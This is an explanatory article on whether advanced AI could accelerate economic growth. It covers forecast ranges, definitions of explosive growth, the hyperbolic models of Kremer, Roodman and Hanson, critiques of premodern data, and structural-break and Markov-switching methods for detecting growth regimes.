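# Economic growth under transformative AI: forecasts, changes of regime and the measurement of welfare

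## Growth rates, levels and the terms of the debate

Economic growth is the increase over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. In the United States, output per person has grown at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, and many long-range projections assume that rate will continue. Advanced AI has cast doubt on that assumption. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, though he expects the tasks that machines still cannot do to slow the change. Others are far more confident that growth will or will not accelerate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several forecasts as yearly rates. Work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, at the low end, implies a gain of about 0.12 percent a year over a decade, while the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner,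 at the high end, suggests that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the 2020s.

The debate centres on three questions. The first is whether AI could raise growth above its usual 2 percent a year, and which feedbacks and bottlenecks would determine whether it does. The second is whether real GDP, the usual measure, would capture such a change as prices collapse and new goods appear. The third is whether a rise in real GDP would still mean that people live better, since AI may also change how income is distributed, how long people live and what they care about.

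### The quantities

Real GDP (gross domestic product) is the value of the goods and services produced in a country in a period, adjusted for changes in prices. If the money value of output rises 5 percent while prices rise 3 percent, real GDP has grown by about 2 percent. The change in prices is harder to measure when the goods themselves are changing. Gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world, and GDP per person is GDP divided by population.

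These totals can grow at different speeds. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, notes that many economists split GWP growth into three parts: population growth, catch-up growth in countries that adopt existing technology, and growth of GDP per person at the frontier (the richest and most technologically advanced economies). Frontier GDP per person has grown by about 2 percent a year, and GWP by about 3 percent. China's GDP grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018 through catch-up growth, which is not available to a country already at the frontier.

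Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when methods improve or when the same workers get more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of capital and labour combined, so it excludes the gain from adding machines. Suppose output and capital each grow 3 percent in a year and hours worked grow 1 percent. If capital is weighted by one third and labour by two thirds, roughly their historical shares of income, the extra inputs explain about 1.7 percentage points of the growth in output. The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth. Economists usually interpret this remainder as better technology, although it also includes measurement errors.

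A production function is a rule that gives the output an economy can make from the inputs it has. The usual form in this literature is

Y = F(AK, BL),

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. A and B stand for technology. A rise in A makes each machine do the work of more machines, and a rise in B makes each worker do the work of more workers, so that doubling B has the same effect on output as doubling the workforce. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey that explains the economics for outsiders, assume constant returns to scale: double the Earth, with all its people and equipment, and output presumably doubles.

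Adding to one input alone raises output less than adding to all of them. In Davidson's example, a world keeps making laptops, which raise output at first, but eventually nobody is left to use new ones. If firms compete, they pay each input what its last unit adds to output. This determines the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. It equals the wage times L, divided by Y.

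### Substitution and the industrial growth regime

The value of extra machines depends on how well they can substitute for people. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this as the percentage by which buyers increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 percent.

Left and right shoes have an elasticity of substitution of zero, because people won't buy left shoes without right ones at any price. Food and other goods have an elasticity between zero and 1. When food was scarce, its price rose so much that people spent a larger share of their income on it, and as it became abundant, that share fell. At exactly 1, changes in price and quantity cancel out, so shares of spending stay constant. Factory-made and handmade goods have an elasticity above 1, so as factory-made goods became plentiful, people devoted a larger share of their spending to them.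 Petrol from two stations on the same street comes close to perfect substitution, where the elasticity is infinite and people buy only the cheaper product.

The value 1 matters because the scarce input sets a ceiling on output only when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below it. The standard formula with a fixed elasticity is Y = ((AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. Suppose BL stays at 100 while AK rises from 100 to 1,000. With σ = 0.5, output goes from 50 to about 91, and no amount of capital can raise it above 100. With σ = 2, output goes from 400 to about 1,730 and has no upper limit.

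On present evidence, the economy is on the side with the ceiling. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later and shorter version of their survey, put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no more than 1. They use "transformative AI" only for AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra defined the term by its result, as AI that drives GWP growth to around 20 to 30 percent a year. An AI system could meet the first definition but not the second if, for instance, regulators kept it out of most workplaces.

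As long as labour limits output, growth can continue only if B keeps rising. If B rises 2 percent a year, with a steady workforce and enough saving for capital to keep up, then output, capital and effective labour all grow at 2 percent, and the split of income between workers and owners stays the same. This matches two long-run regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out in 1957, now known as the Kaldor facts. Output per person grows at a roughly constant rate, and the labour share of income is roughly constant. These facts describe the industrial growth regime. A growth regime is a long period in which one stable process governs growth.

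Recent data cast doubt on the stability of the labour share. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, puts the labour share for American business outside farming at 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The previous low, 52.8 percent, was set in the second quarter. Growth has been steadier, with output per hour rising 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, against a long-run average of 2.2 percent. The labour share was already drifting down before today's AI systems existed, so its fall alone is weak evidence that AI has begun to change the growth regime.

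### Levels and rates

Small differences in a growth rate compound into large differences in output. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, therefore recommend first deciding how much richer a country will be in 15 years and then working out the yearly rate. If output becomes m times as large in n years, the yearly rate is m^(1/n) − 1. Doubling output in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, which is why Moll and Imas call growth of 4 to 5 percent "already massive".

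| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Growth of 2 percent a year for 150 years multiplies output by about 19. At 30 percent a year, the same increase takes a little over 11 years. If growth speeds up gradually, reaching a given level of output by a given date requires even faster growth in the later years to make up for the slower early ones.

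Loose wording can obscure large differences in forecast growth rates. Moll and Imas quote the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and they read this as growth of 100 percent a year. But the phrase does not specify how long each doubling takes. Two doublings over the decade would need growth of about 15 percent a year, and one doubling would need about 7 percent.

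Many of the disputes also confuse a one-time rise in the level of output with a lasting rise in its growth rate. A technology can cause either, and for some years the two look alike. Suppose two countries are each growing at 2 percent a year. In the first, AI makes everything 20 percent more productive over ten years and then adds nothing further, so growth runs at 3.9 percent for the decade and drops back to 2. In the second, AI speeds up invention and growth rises permanently to 3 percent. After ten years, output is 20 percent above its old path in the first country and 10 percent above in the second. After fifty years, it is still 20 percent above in the first but 63 percent above in the second, and the gap continues to widen.

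Many cautious forecasts describe a level effect, in which growth rises only temporarily. One scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* assumes a gain of 7 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percent a year, with growth returning to its historical 2.07 percent from 2036. Davidson explains that in task-based models of automation, automating a fixed set of tasks also raises growth only temporarily. A lasting rise requires either a continuing stream of newly automated tasks or full automation. A forecast of a modest gain from today's AI may therefore be compatible with a forecast of much faster growth from machines that can do every job.

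### Four shapes of growth

A growth rate can also change as the economy gets larger. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies AI capability rather than GDP, but the equation at the start of his paper is common in growth economics too. Writing X for the growing quantity, it is

dX/dt = kX^r,

which means that the amount added per unit of time depends on how much there is already. With r = 0 the addition is always the same size and growth is linear. With r = 1 the addition is a fixed percentage and growth is exponential, as in the industrial regime. With r above 1 the percentage itself rises with X. That is hyperbolic growth, and its equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

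Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Ord shows that the infinity is a by-product of setting dX/dt to a power of X. The time X takes to rise from one level to the next is the gap divided by the speed. If those times, added up over all higher levels, have a finite sum, X reaches infinity on a definite date; otherwise it never does. When dX/dt = X log X, the sum is infinite, so the growth rate rises for ever but X stays finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek distinguish a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time.

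All four quantities in the table below start at 100 and at first grow by 5 a year. In the column headed "Faster than exponential, no end date", the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential, no end date | Hyperbolic (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 125 | 128 | 133 | 133 |
| 10 | 150 | 165 | 191 | 200 |
| 15 | 175 | 212 | 306 | 400 |
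| 19 | 195 | 259 | 488 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 200 | 272 | 557 | infinite |

The hyperbolic column doubles in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half. If the intervals keep halving, infinitely many doublings fit into exactly twenty years. After five years, the hyperbolic column and the one next to it are equal to the nearest whole number, so it would be hard to distinguish them from a short run of data.

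Economists can use such an equation without believing that output will become infinite. Exponential growth often describes the early part of an S-shaped curve well, before the curve flattens. Ord treats hyperbolic growth in the same way, with the infinite value marking a date before which something left out of the model must begin to limit growth. Trammell and Korinek suggest that land or energy might be the limit for an economy. The model may still be accurate until then, and that period could include most of what anyone cares about.

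### What counts as explosive

Explosive growth usually means growth about ten times as fast as today's. Davidson defines it as GWP growth above 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, also require a tenfold acceleration, but they define it as a year in which GWP exceeds 130 percent of its highest previous level, which excludes a rebound from a disaster. Moll and Imas argue about "double-digit" growth in advanced economies, a much lower threshold, though they have also bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. Other writers ask only whether growth is faster than exponential.

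These tests disagree about quite simple cases. Suppose that the whole world, rich countries included, follows one of these paths:

| Path | Reaches 10% a year | Exceeds 30% a year | Exceeds 130% of previous peak | Growth rate keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 16.6% for 15 years | yes | no | no | no |
| Output triples over four years, then grows 2% | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Output falls 40%, then rebounds 40% | yes | yes | no | no |
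| Hyperbolic growth from 2%, first 39 years | no | no | no | yes |

The tripling is a pure level effect, but it happens in so few years that it counts as explosive on both of the 30 percent definitions. It is a serious possibility, since one of Erdil and Besiroglu's three arguments for explosive growth is that very rapid automation could produce such a surge, perhaps a temporary one. The equation for the hyperbolic path, by contrast, reaches infinity in year 50, but annual growth stays below 10 percent for the first 39 years and below 30 percent for the first 46.

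Even within a single model, how much automation explosive growth requires depends on the growth rate chosen as the threshold. In simulations described in *AI and explosive growth redux*, by the research group Epoch AI, growth can pass 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks. That is enough for "double-digit" growth and for the bottom of Cotra's range. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI to automate 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

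## Whether such growth would be unprecedented

### The fastest growth on record

Several countries have already grown at rates that would count as fast, or even explosive, on the definitions above.

| Economy | Real GDP growth per year | Main source of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1979–2018 | 9.5% | adopting existing technology |
| Japan, 1950–1973 | about 9% | rebuilding, then adopting existing technology |
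| United States, 1941–1943 | about 18% | idle capacity and war production |
| Guyana, 2022 | over 60% | new offshore oil fields |

China and Japan were catching up with richer countries, and such growth slows as a country runs out of things to copy. Japan's growth rate fell by more than half after 1973. Guyana's rapid growth came from oil that foreign companies had recently found offshore. A new field reaches full production within a few years and then adds nothing further to growth, so this was a one-time rise in the level of output, and it was so large only because Guyana has fewer than a million people.

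The United States is the only frontier economy in the table. It entered the war with workers and factories still idle from the Depression, then drew millions more people into work. Output fell by more than a tenth in 1946. The episode is good evidence that a rich country can reorganise production quickly, but not that technology can improve at 18 percent a year. Over longer periods, American growth has been very steady. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), a statistical study of twelve thousand years of growth, puts the average growth of US output per person since 1820 at 1.7 percent a year. The world economy's fastest sustained growth was about 5 percent a year, between 1950 and 1973.

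AI-driven growth of 10 percent a year in a poor country would have precedents even if it lasted for decades, and a single year at 30 percent would be rare but not new. In a frontier economy, growth of 10 percent a year would be unprecedented if it lasted more than about five years, or if it came in peacetime with low unemployment. For the world as a whole, a decade of growth much above 5 percent a year would be unprecedented.

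World growth could reach a record rate partly because poorer people catch up with richer ones. Davidson noted that if AI gave everyone the consumption of people who now spend $1 million a year, GWP per person would rise a hundredfold, which would take about 18 years at 30 percent annual growth. His reviewer, Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*), replied in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* that this is a different kind of claim. Average income in the United States is already about 100 times that of the poorest countries, and economists mostly attribute the gap to weak property rights, corruption and conflict. Jones had seen no argument that AI would solve those problems. Davidson answered that some of the gap comes from a shortage of skills, which AI could supply, since highly skilled people who move to poor countries usually still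 earn high salaries there.

### More people, more ideas, more food

The main historical argument for expecting a break is that the growth rate itself has risen over a much longer record. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained that rise with a feedback loop in which larger populations produce more inventions, and those inventions allow populations to grow further.

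The loop starts from the fact that an idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce ideas twice as fast. Kremer sets the growth rate of technology, A, equal to gp, where g is research productivity per person and p is population.

Better technology produces more food. With the amount of land fixed, output is Y = Ap^α, where A is the level of technology and p is population. The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before.

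Finally, Kremer follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that population grows whenever income per person is above a subsistence level, until crowding pushes income back down to that level. The population that a given technology can support is therefore proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is two thirds, the exponent is 3, and a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 percent more people at the same income per person.

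Putting the steps together gives

(dp/dt)/p = [g/(1 − α)] × p,

so the growth rate of population is proportional to population. Multiplying both sides by p gives dp/dt = cp², with c standing for g/(1 − α). This is the hyperbolic equation of the previous section with r = 2. The result does not depend on the exact form of the research equation. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, and growth is still hyperbolic.

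Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates reaching back a million years. Some of them are:

| Year | World population (millions) | Growth per year until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.07% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% |
| 600 | 200 | 0.05% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

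Across the whole series, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year. When the growth rate is proportional to population, the equation reaches infinity in 1 divided by the current growth rate years. With 3 billion people in 1960, the fitted rule gives growth of 1.6 percent a year and an infinite population 63 years later, in 2023. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot did a similar calculation in 1960 and, presumably as a joke, gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as Roodman noted in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language account of his research.

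Kremer's fuller model allows for this slowdown. Population growth has an upper limit, but technology improves faster as population grows, so technology eventually grows faster than population and income per person begins to rise. At low incomes, extra money means more surviving children. At high incomes, people choose to have fewer, perhaps because their time has become more valuable or because they spend more on educating each child. Population growth then falls as incomes rise, and extra output no longer produces extra inventors. AI enters the debate as a possible substitute for those inventors.

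Kremer also used a natural experiment. When the ice melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The chance of getting that order at random is 1 in 120. But the five regions also differ in much besides size, and the model fits their population densities less well than their ranking. To match the Old World's density, Kremer needed a value of c about six times the one from his world data, and even then the model gave the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated density.

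### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman turned from population to GWP, on the grounds that output is a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. His series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars, for a total of $1.6 billion. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. Stripped of its technicalities, his equation is

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shock,

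where Y is GWP, s reflects how much output people reinvest and δ is mostly depreciation. B measures how strongly growth depends on size. At B = 0 growth is exponential, at any value above zero it is hyperbolic, and Kremer's simple model corresponds to B = 1.

Most earlier researchers had fitted a smooth curve and treated each gap between curve and data as a separate error. But a plague in one century leaves a smaller economy for the next. Roodman therefore used a type of random process from mathematical finance, in which small shocks arrive continuously and each one affects later growth. He then looked for the values of s, B, δ and the size of the shocks that made each figure in the series most likely, given the figure before it.

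His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so a doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by a little under half. When he ran the fitted model 10,000 times from the starting figure, actual GWP stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. In simulations starting from 2019, half of the paths reach infinity by 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years on either side. He put the probability that output never explodes at about 10^−69. That figure holds only if the equation is right, so it is almost no guide to how confident anyone should be.

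The projected date of the explosion depends on the data used. Adding estimates back to a million BCE and using yearly figures after 1950 moves the median to 2060, while using population alone gives 2175. With GWP per person, or with French GDP per person as a stand-in for the frontier, the typical simulated path explodes before 6600 BCE. The model therefore works for total output, which grew for most of history because population did, but fails badly for output per person, the quantity at issue in rich countries today.

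Roodman also checked how well the model would have predicted each GWP figure from earlier ones alone. The 1820 figure was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and those for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. All the figures since 1990 were low in the forecast range. The industrial revolution was more sudden than the model predicted, and recent growth has been slower. A smooth hyperbola ending in 2047 with B at 0.55 implies growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019 and nearly 9 percent now, while the actual rate is about 3 percent.

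Like Ord, Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that something is missing from the model. He suggests it may be the time innovations take to spread, how people adapt, or the limited flow of energy from the sun. When he added a stock of natural resources that economic activity depletes, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that output "may yet greatly increase", most plausibly through AI.

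He bases this on theory as well as on the fit. Suppose labour, capital, skills and technology all start at 1 and together produce 1 unit of output. If investment doubles all four in a generation, output rises to 4, because there is twice as much labour, capital and skill, and technology makes them twice as productive. Investment in the next generation is then four times as large, so it adds 4 to each input instead of 1. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. Steady growth almost never occurs in models where output feeds back into every input like this. Economists usually obtain it by assuming that some input, often technology, grows at a fixed rate that doesn't depend on output. This is a fair reason to doubt that 2 percent growth is a law of nature, but it doesn't show whether the feedback into technology is now strong enough to matter.

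### Hanson's sequence of modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits much the same history without continuous acceleration. He supposes that a few ways of making a living each grow at a constant rate, and that the faster ones start out too small to affect the total.

Total growth can accelerate even if each part of the economy grows at a constant rate. If an old part of size 100 doubles every 900 years and a new part of size 1 doubles every 15, total growth starts at 0.12 percent a year. It rises to 0.5 percent after 50 years, 2.3 percent after 100 and 4.3 percent after 150, then levels off just below 5 percent. During the first century, an observer could easily mistake this for hyperbolic growth.

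Hanson first tried a sum of four such modes. He prefers a later version, which combines three of them using the constant-elasticity formula that the previous section applied to capital and labour. This formula lets a new mode depend on the old one and take over gradually.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Largest part from | Doubling time, preferred version | Largest part from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
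| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson has no good interpretation of the unnamed mode, which seems to be there only to make the shift from farming to industry slow enough.

In Hanson's preferred version, the world economy grew more than a hundred times as fast in each growth mode as in the one before. If another mode arrives and the pattern holds, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. The version that simply adds the modes together gives doubling times from about 18 days to four years, and doubling every four years means growth of 19 percent a year, which is below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. The timing is even less certain. One method of extrapolation puts the next transition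 between 2067 and 2120, while another gives dates that include 1976 and 1996, both of which had passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. He makes the forecast conditional on a faster mode being possible, and he bases it on two or three past transitions.

Roodman objects that the model has little theory behind it. Taken literally, the model means that the seeds of every economic revolution, including those still to come, were already present two million years ago. In a reply to Garfinkel, whose critique comes next, he added that Hanson's logic leads to much the same conclusion as his own, since a mode in which the economy doubles in weeks would soon give way to one in which it doubles in seconds. The two readings differ mainly over when growth would speed up and what signs would come first. If growth depends on size, it should rise broadly as the world economy expands, whereas if a new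 mode is coming, some small part of the economy should already be growing at the new rate while the total looks normal.

Historical data could also distinguish the two models, if the figures were good enough. A hyperbola implies that growth was speeding up throughout the farming era, while Hanson's model implies that the growth rate stayed level. In the population table above, population rises almost thirtyfold between 4000 BC and AD 600 with no increase in the growth rate, which favours Hanson's model. The centuries after 1500 favour the hyperbola, because the growth rate kept rising for more than 400 years. Recent decades fit neither model well. In Hanson's preferred version, the industrial mode should have made up half the economy by 2020, which implies world growth of between 5 and 6 percent a year.

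### How far the early figures can be trusted

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argues that the premodern figures cannot support any such comparison. As far as he could tell, the population estimates that Kremer used for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Agreement between datasets is weak evidence that they are accurate, because their compilers copied from one another. Kremer and Roodman both took most of their early population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Hanson used a GWP series by the economist Brad De Long, who had built it on Kremer's population figures. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates of income per person underlie most long-run GDP series, also drew heavily on the atlas for the period before 1500, according to What We Owe the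 Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). The studies by Kremer, Roodman and Hanson therefore rely largely on the same guesses, so they provide much less evidence than three independent studies would.

An error in the estimated population for AD 1 could make growth appear to accelerate when it did not. The usual estimate of 170 million implies that population grew by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061 percent a year from then until 1500. If the population was instead 255 million, the rates would be 0.042 and 0.034 percent.

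Garfinkel also looked at archaeological population series based on the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. He found these at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. He thinks that growth clearly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, and that a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a long-standing trend. He adds that Kremer's model probably gives innovation too large a role in premodern growth.

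Each part of this critique has a reply. Kremer had pointed out that random errors in the population figures would tend to hide a link between size and growth, not create one. Roodman raised all the early GWP figures and then lowered them, changing older figures by more, and the median explosion date ranged only from 2043 to 2050. This test is weaker than it looks, because it shifts neighbouring figures in the same direction, whereas the worry is about errors in one figure relative to the next. Replying to Garfinkel, Roodman also argued that much of the critique is aimed at B = 1, although any B above zero gives hyperbolic growth, and Garfinkel accepted the point.

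In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the data from AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. He thought this removed one piece of support for continuous acceleration but not the rest, since growth was certainly slower before farming than after it and rose again after 1500. Three exponentials also have more parameters than one hyperbola, so they ought to fit better even if they are wrong. This is a fair objection to Hanson's model but a weaker one to Garfinkel's, because someone who thinks the early record is mostly noise does not need a model that fits it.

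England has much better records. English wages rose when plague killed workers and fell as the population recovered, so wages alone are a poor guide to productivity. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) allowed for these swings and estimated productivity growth from 1250 to 1870. They found no growth before 1600, then growth of 2 percent per decade until 1800 and 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860. They attribute much of the faster growth in total output during the industrial revolution to the declining importance of land in production rather than to productivity growth. An economy that depends less on land can add workers without running so quickly into diminishing returns.

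Three and a half centuries of zero growth followed by a definite start looks more like a change of regime than a smooth curve. This does not settle the matter, because with α at two thirds, Kremer's fitted rule implies that technology worldwide improved by about 0.07 percent a year in that period, or roughly a quarter over the 350 years, and one country could easily have missed out on a gain that slow. On the English dates, growth also started almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which counts against the view that the political reforms of that time caused it.

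### The steady century and the size of the jump

The best-measured part of the record shows the least acceleration. Growth of income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 percent a year over the nineteenth century, as Kremer observed, but there was no comparable rise in the twentieth. Roodman replies that economists lack a good explanation for this steadiness. The most natural candidate is population growth, yet population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s while income per person kept growing at much the same pace. The steady period could therefore be a pause of a century or so, but the same could be said of any steady period. The argument weakens confidence that growth will stay at 2 percent more than it supports any particular higher rate.

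Benjamin Jones, reviewing Davidson's report, accepts that growth once accelerated a great deal. He relies on an argument by the economist Lant Pritchett that does not depend on ancient data. People cannot survive below some minimum income, and Americans now have about 100 times that minimum. If their income had always grown at 2 percent a year, it would have been at the minimum about 230 years ago, so growth at that rate cannot have been going on for much longer.

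Jones rejects the step from that acceleration to growth of 30 percent. Davidson had argued that growth rose tenfold in the past, from 0.3 to 3 percent a year, and so might rise tenfold again. But if ancient growth was 0.03 percent, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the rise was infinite. In every case, growth rose by about 3 percentage points. Jones considers this measure more robust, and nothing in history resembles a jump of 27 points, from 3 to 30 percent.

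Davidson agreed that the ratio is sensitive and said he would rely on it less. He then imagined an economist in 1600 who wrongly rules out growth of 3 percent because the rate has never risen by more than 0.3 percentage points. Davidson also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of the world economy, which excludes the very low starting points. The right measure depends on the mechanism behind growth. In Kremer's loop and Hanson's modes, growth rates multiply, so ratios are the natural comparison. After a one-off transition, neither the ratio nor the difference helps predict later growth.

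Jones's other argument is about scale. At 30 percent a year, income per person would rise about 700-fold in 25 years. Over the whole of history, it has risen 100-fold, from bare survival to the present American level. Davidson replied that this comparison leaves out most early progress, which went into feeding more people instead of making them richer. Jones conceded the point but answered that duration matters more, since a century at 30 percent would multiply income by 250 billion. He found a limited period of such growth, such as a decade, more plausible. Even a decade would multiply income by about 14, as much as 130 years of 2 percent growth.

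## How economists model a change of growth regime

Past growth rates could not settle the argument between Davidson and Benjamin Jones about the size of a possible jump, because the answer depends on how one growth regime changes into another. Economists model that change in two ways. They use statistical models to find shifts in a data series and estimate how often they happen, and structural models to derive the shift from the choices of firms and families.

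### Finding breaks in long series

The standard test for structural breaks, which the econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published in 1998, looks for the dates at which a trend changed without any prior guess about where they lie. Within regime number j, the series follows a straight line:

y_t = β₀ⱼ + β₁ⱼt + u_t,

where u_t is the gap between the line and the data in year t. If y is the logarithm of output per person, the slope β₁ⱼ is its growth rate. The researcher chooses the shortest length that a regime may have. A computer then considers every way of cutting the series into pieces at least that long, fits a line to each piece and keeps the cuts that leave the smallest sum of squared gaps.

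Suppose output per person grows 1 percent a year for fifty years and 2 percent a year for the next fifty. On a log scale, the best single straight line misses output by about 12 percent in the middle and at both ends, while two lines that meet at a break in year 50 fit exactly. Extra breaks always improve the fit, so the researcher tests one break against none, then two against one, and stops when another break improves the fit no more than chance would.

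Prados de la Escosura and Rodríguez-Caballero (2022), in *War, pandemics, and modern economic growth in Europe*, applied this test to 700 years of output per person in six Western European countries. The breaks came at similar dates almost everywhere: near the middle of the fourteenth, fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, in the second quarter of the seventeenth, early in the nineteenth, around 1920, and between 1940 and 1960. The most persistent shocks came with the Black Death and the two world wars. In Britain, trend growth began in the early 1600s, consistent with Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates of English productivity. But outside Britain and the Netherlands, average incomes in the early nineteenth century were close to those around the time of the Black Death, so several breaks had brought no lasting gain. The dates also depend on judgement, because the minimum length of a regime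 differs between countries.

Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell (2001), in *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth*, asked whether shocks to output fade, using data on 16 countries from 1860 to 1989. If a series has a unit root, the shocks are permanent, and a country that loses a tenth of its output stays, on average, a tenth below its old path. Otherwise output returns to its trend. A test that allows only a straight trend can fail to reject a unit root when the trend actually bends once or twice. When they allowed for two breaks, they rejected the unit root in 24 of their 32 series. On this evidence, output usually follows a steady path for decades and rare events shift that path, which is roughly what the idea of a growth regime requires. Most of the countries also grew faster after their second break than before their first.

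The evidence that breaks occurred is stronger than the evidence for their dates. For total American output, one break always falls in 1929, but the other falls in 1942, 1955 or 1978, depending on which features of the trend the model allows to change. More fundamentally, economists cannot distinguish a new steady growth rate from a very long transition using output data alone. A one-time rise in the level of output that took several decades could therefore look like a new regime.

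### Hamilton's switching model

A break test does not estimate the probability of another break. Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, objects to treating past breaks as fixed events, because nobody at the start of the series could have foreseen them with certainty. A full model should therefore include the probability of a change.

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, had already built such a model for the US economy. In its simplest form, growth in quarter t is

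y_t = m₁ + ε_t in an expansion,

y_t = m₂ + ε_t in a recession,

where m₁ and m₂ are the average growth rates of the two regimes and ε_t is random noise. An expansion continues into the next quarter with probability p₁₁ and turns into a recession with probability 1 − p₁₁. A recession continues with probability p₂₂ and ends with probability 1 − p₂₂. Because these odds depend only on the current regime, the sequence of regimes is a Markov chain, and economists call the model Markov switching. In Hamilton (2005), in *What's Real About the Business Cycle?*, the average length of a regime is worked out as 1/(1 − p), where p is its chance of continuing.

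The economist observes only growth, not the regime, and uses a computer to find the values of m₁, m₂, the noise and the two probabilities that make the observed growth rates most likely. The table shows Hamilton's original estimates beside later ones from his survey of the field, *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016). The last column uses the recession dates of the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American business cycles.

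| | Original estimates, 1952–1984 | Output data alone, 1947–2004 | Official recession dates, 1947–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in expansions, per year | 4.7% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Growth in recessions, per year | −1.4% | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Chance that an expansion continues | 0.905 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Chance that a recession continues | 0.755 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Average expansion | 10.5 quarters | 12.5 quarters | 20 quarters |
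| Average recession | 4.1 quarters | 3.8 quarters | 4.5 quarters |

Hamilton also found that a typical recession permanently lowers the level of output by about 3 percent. The economy returns to its old growth rate but does not recover the lost output.

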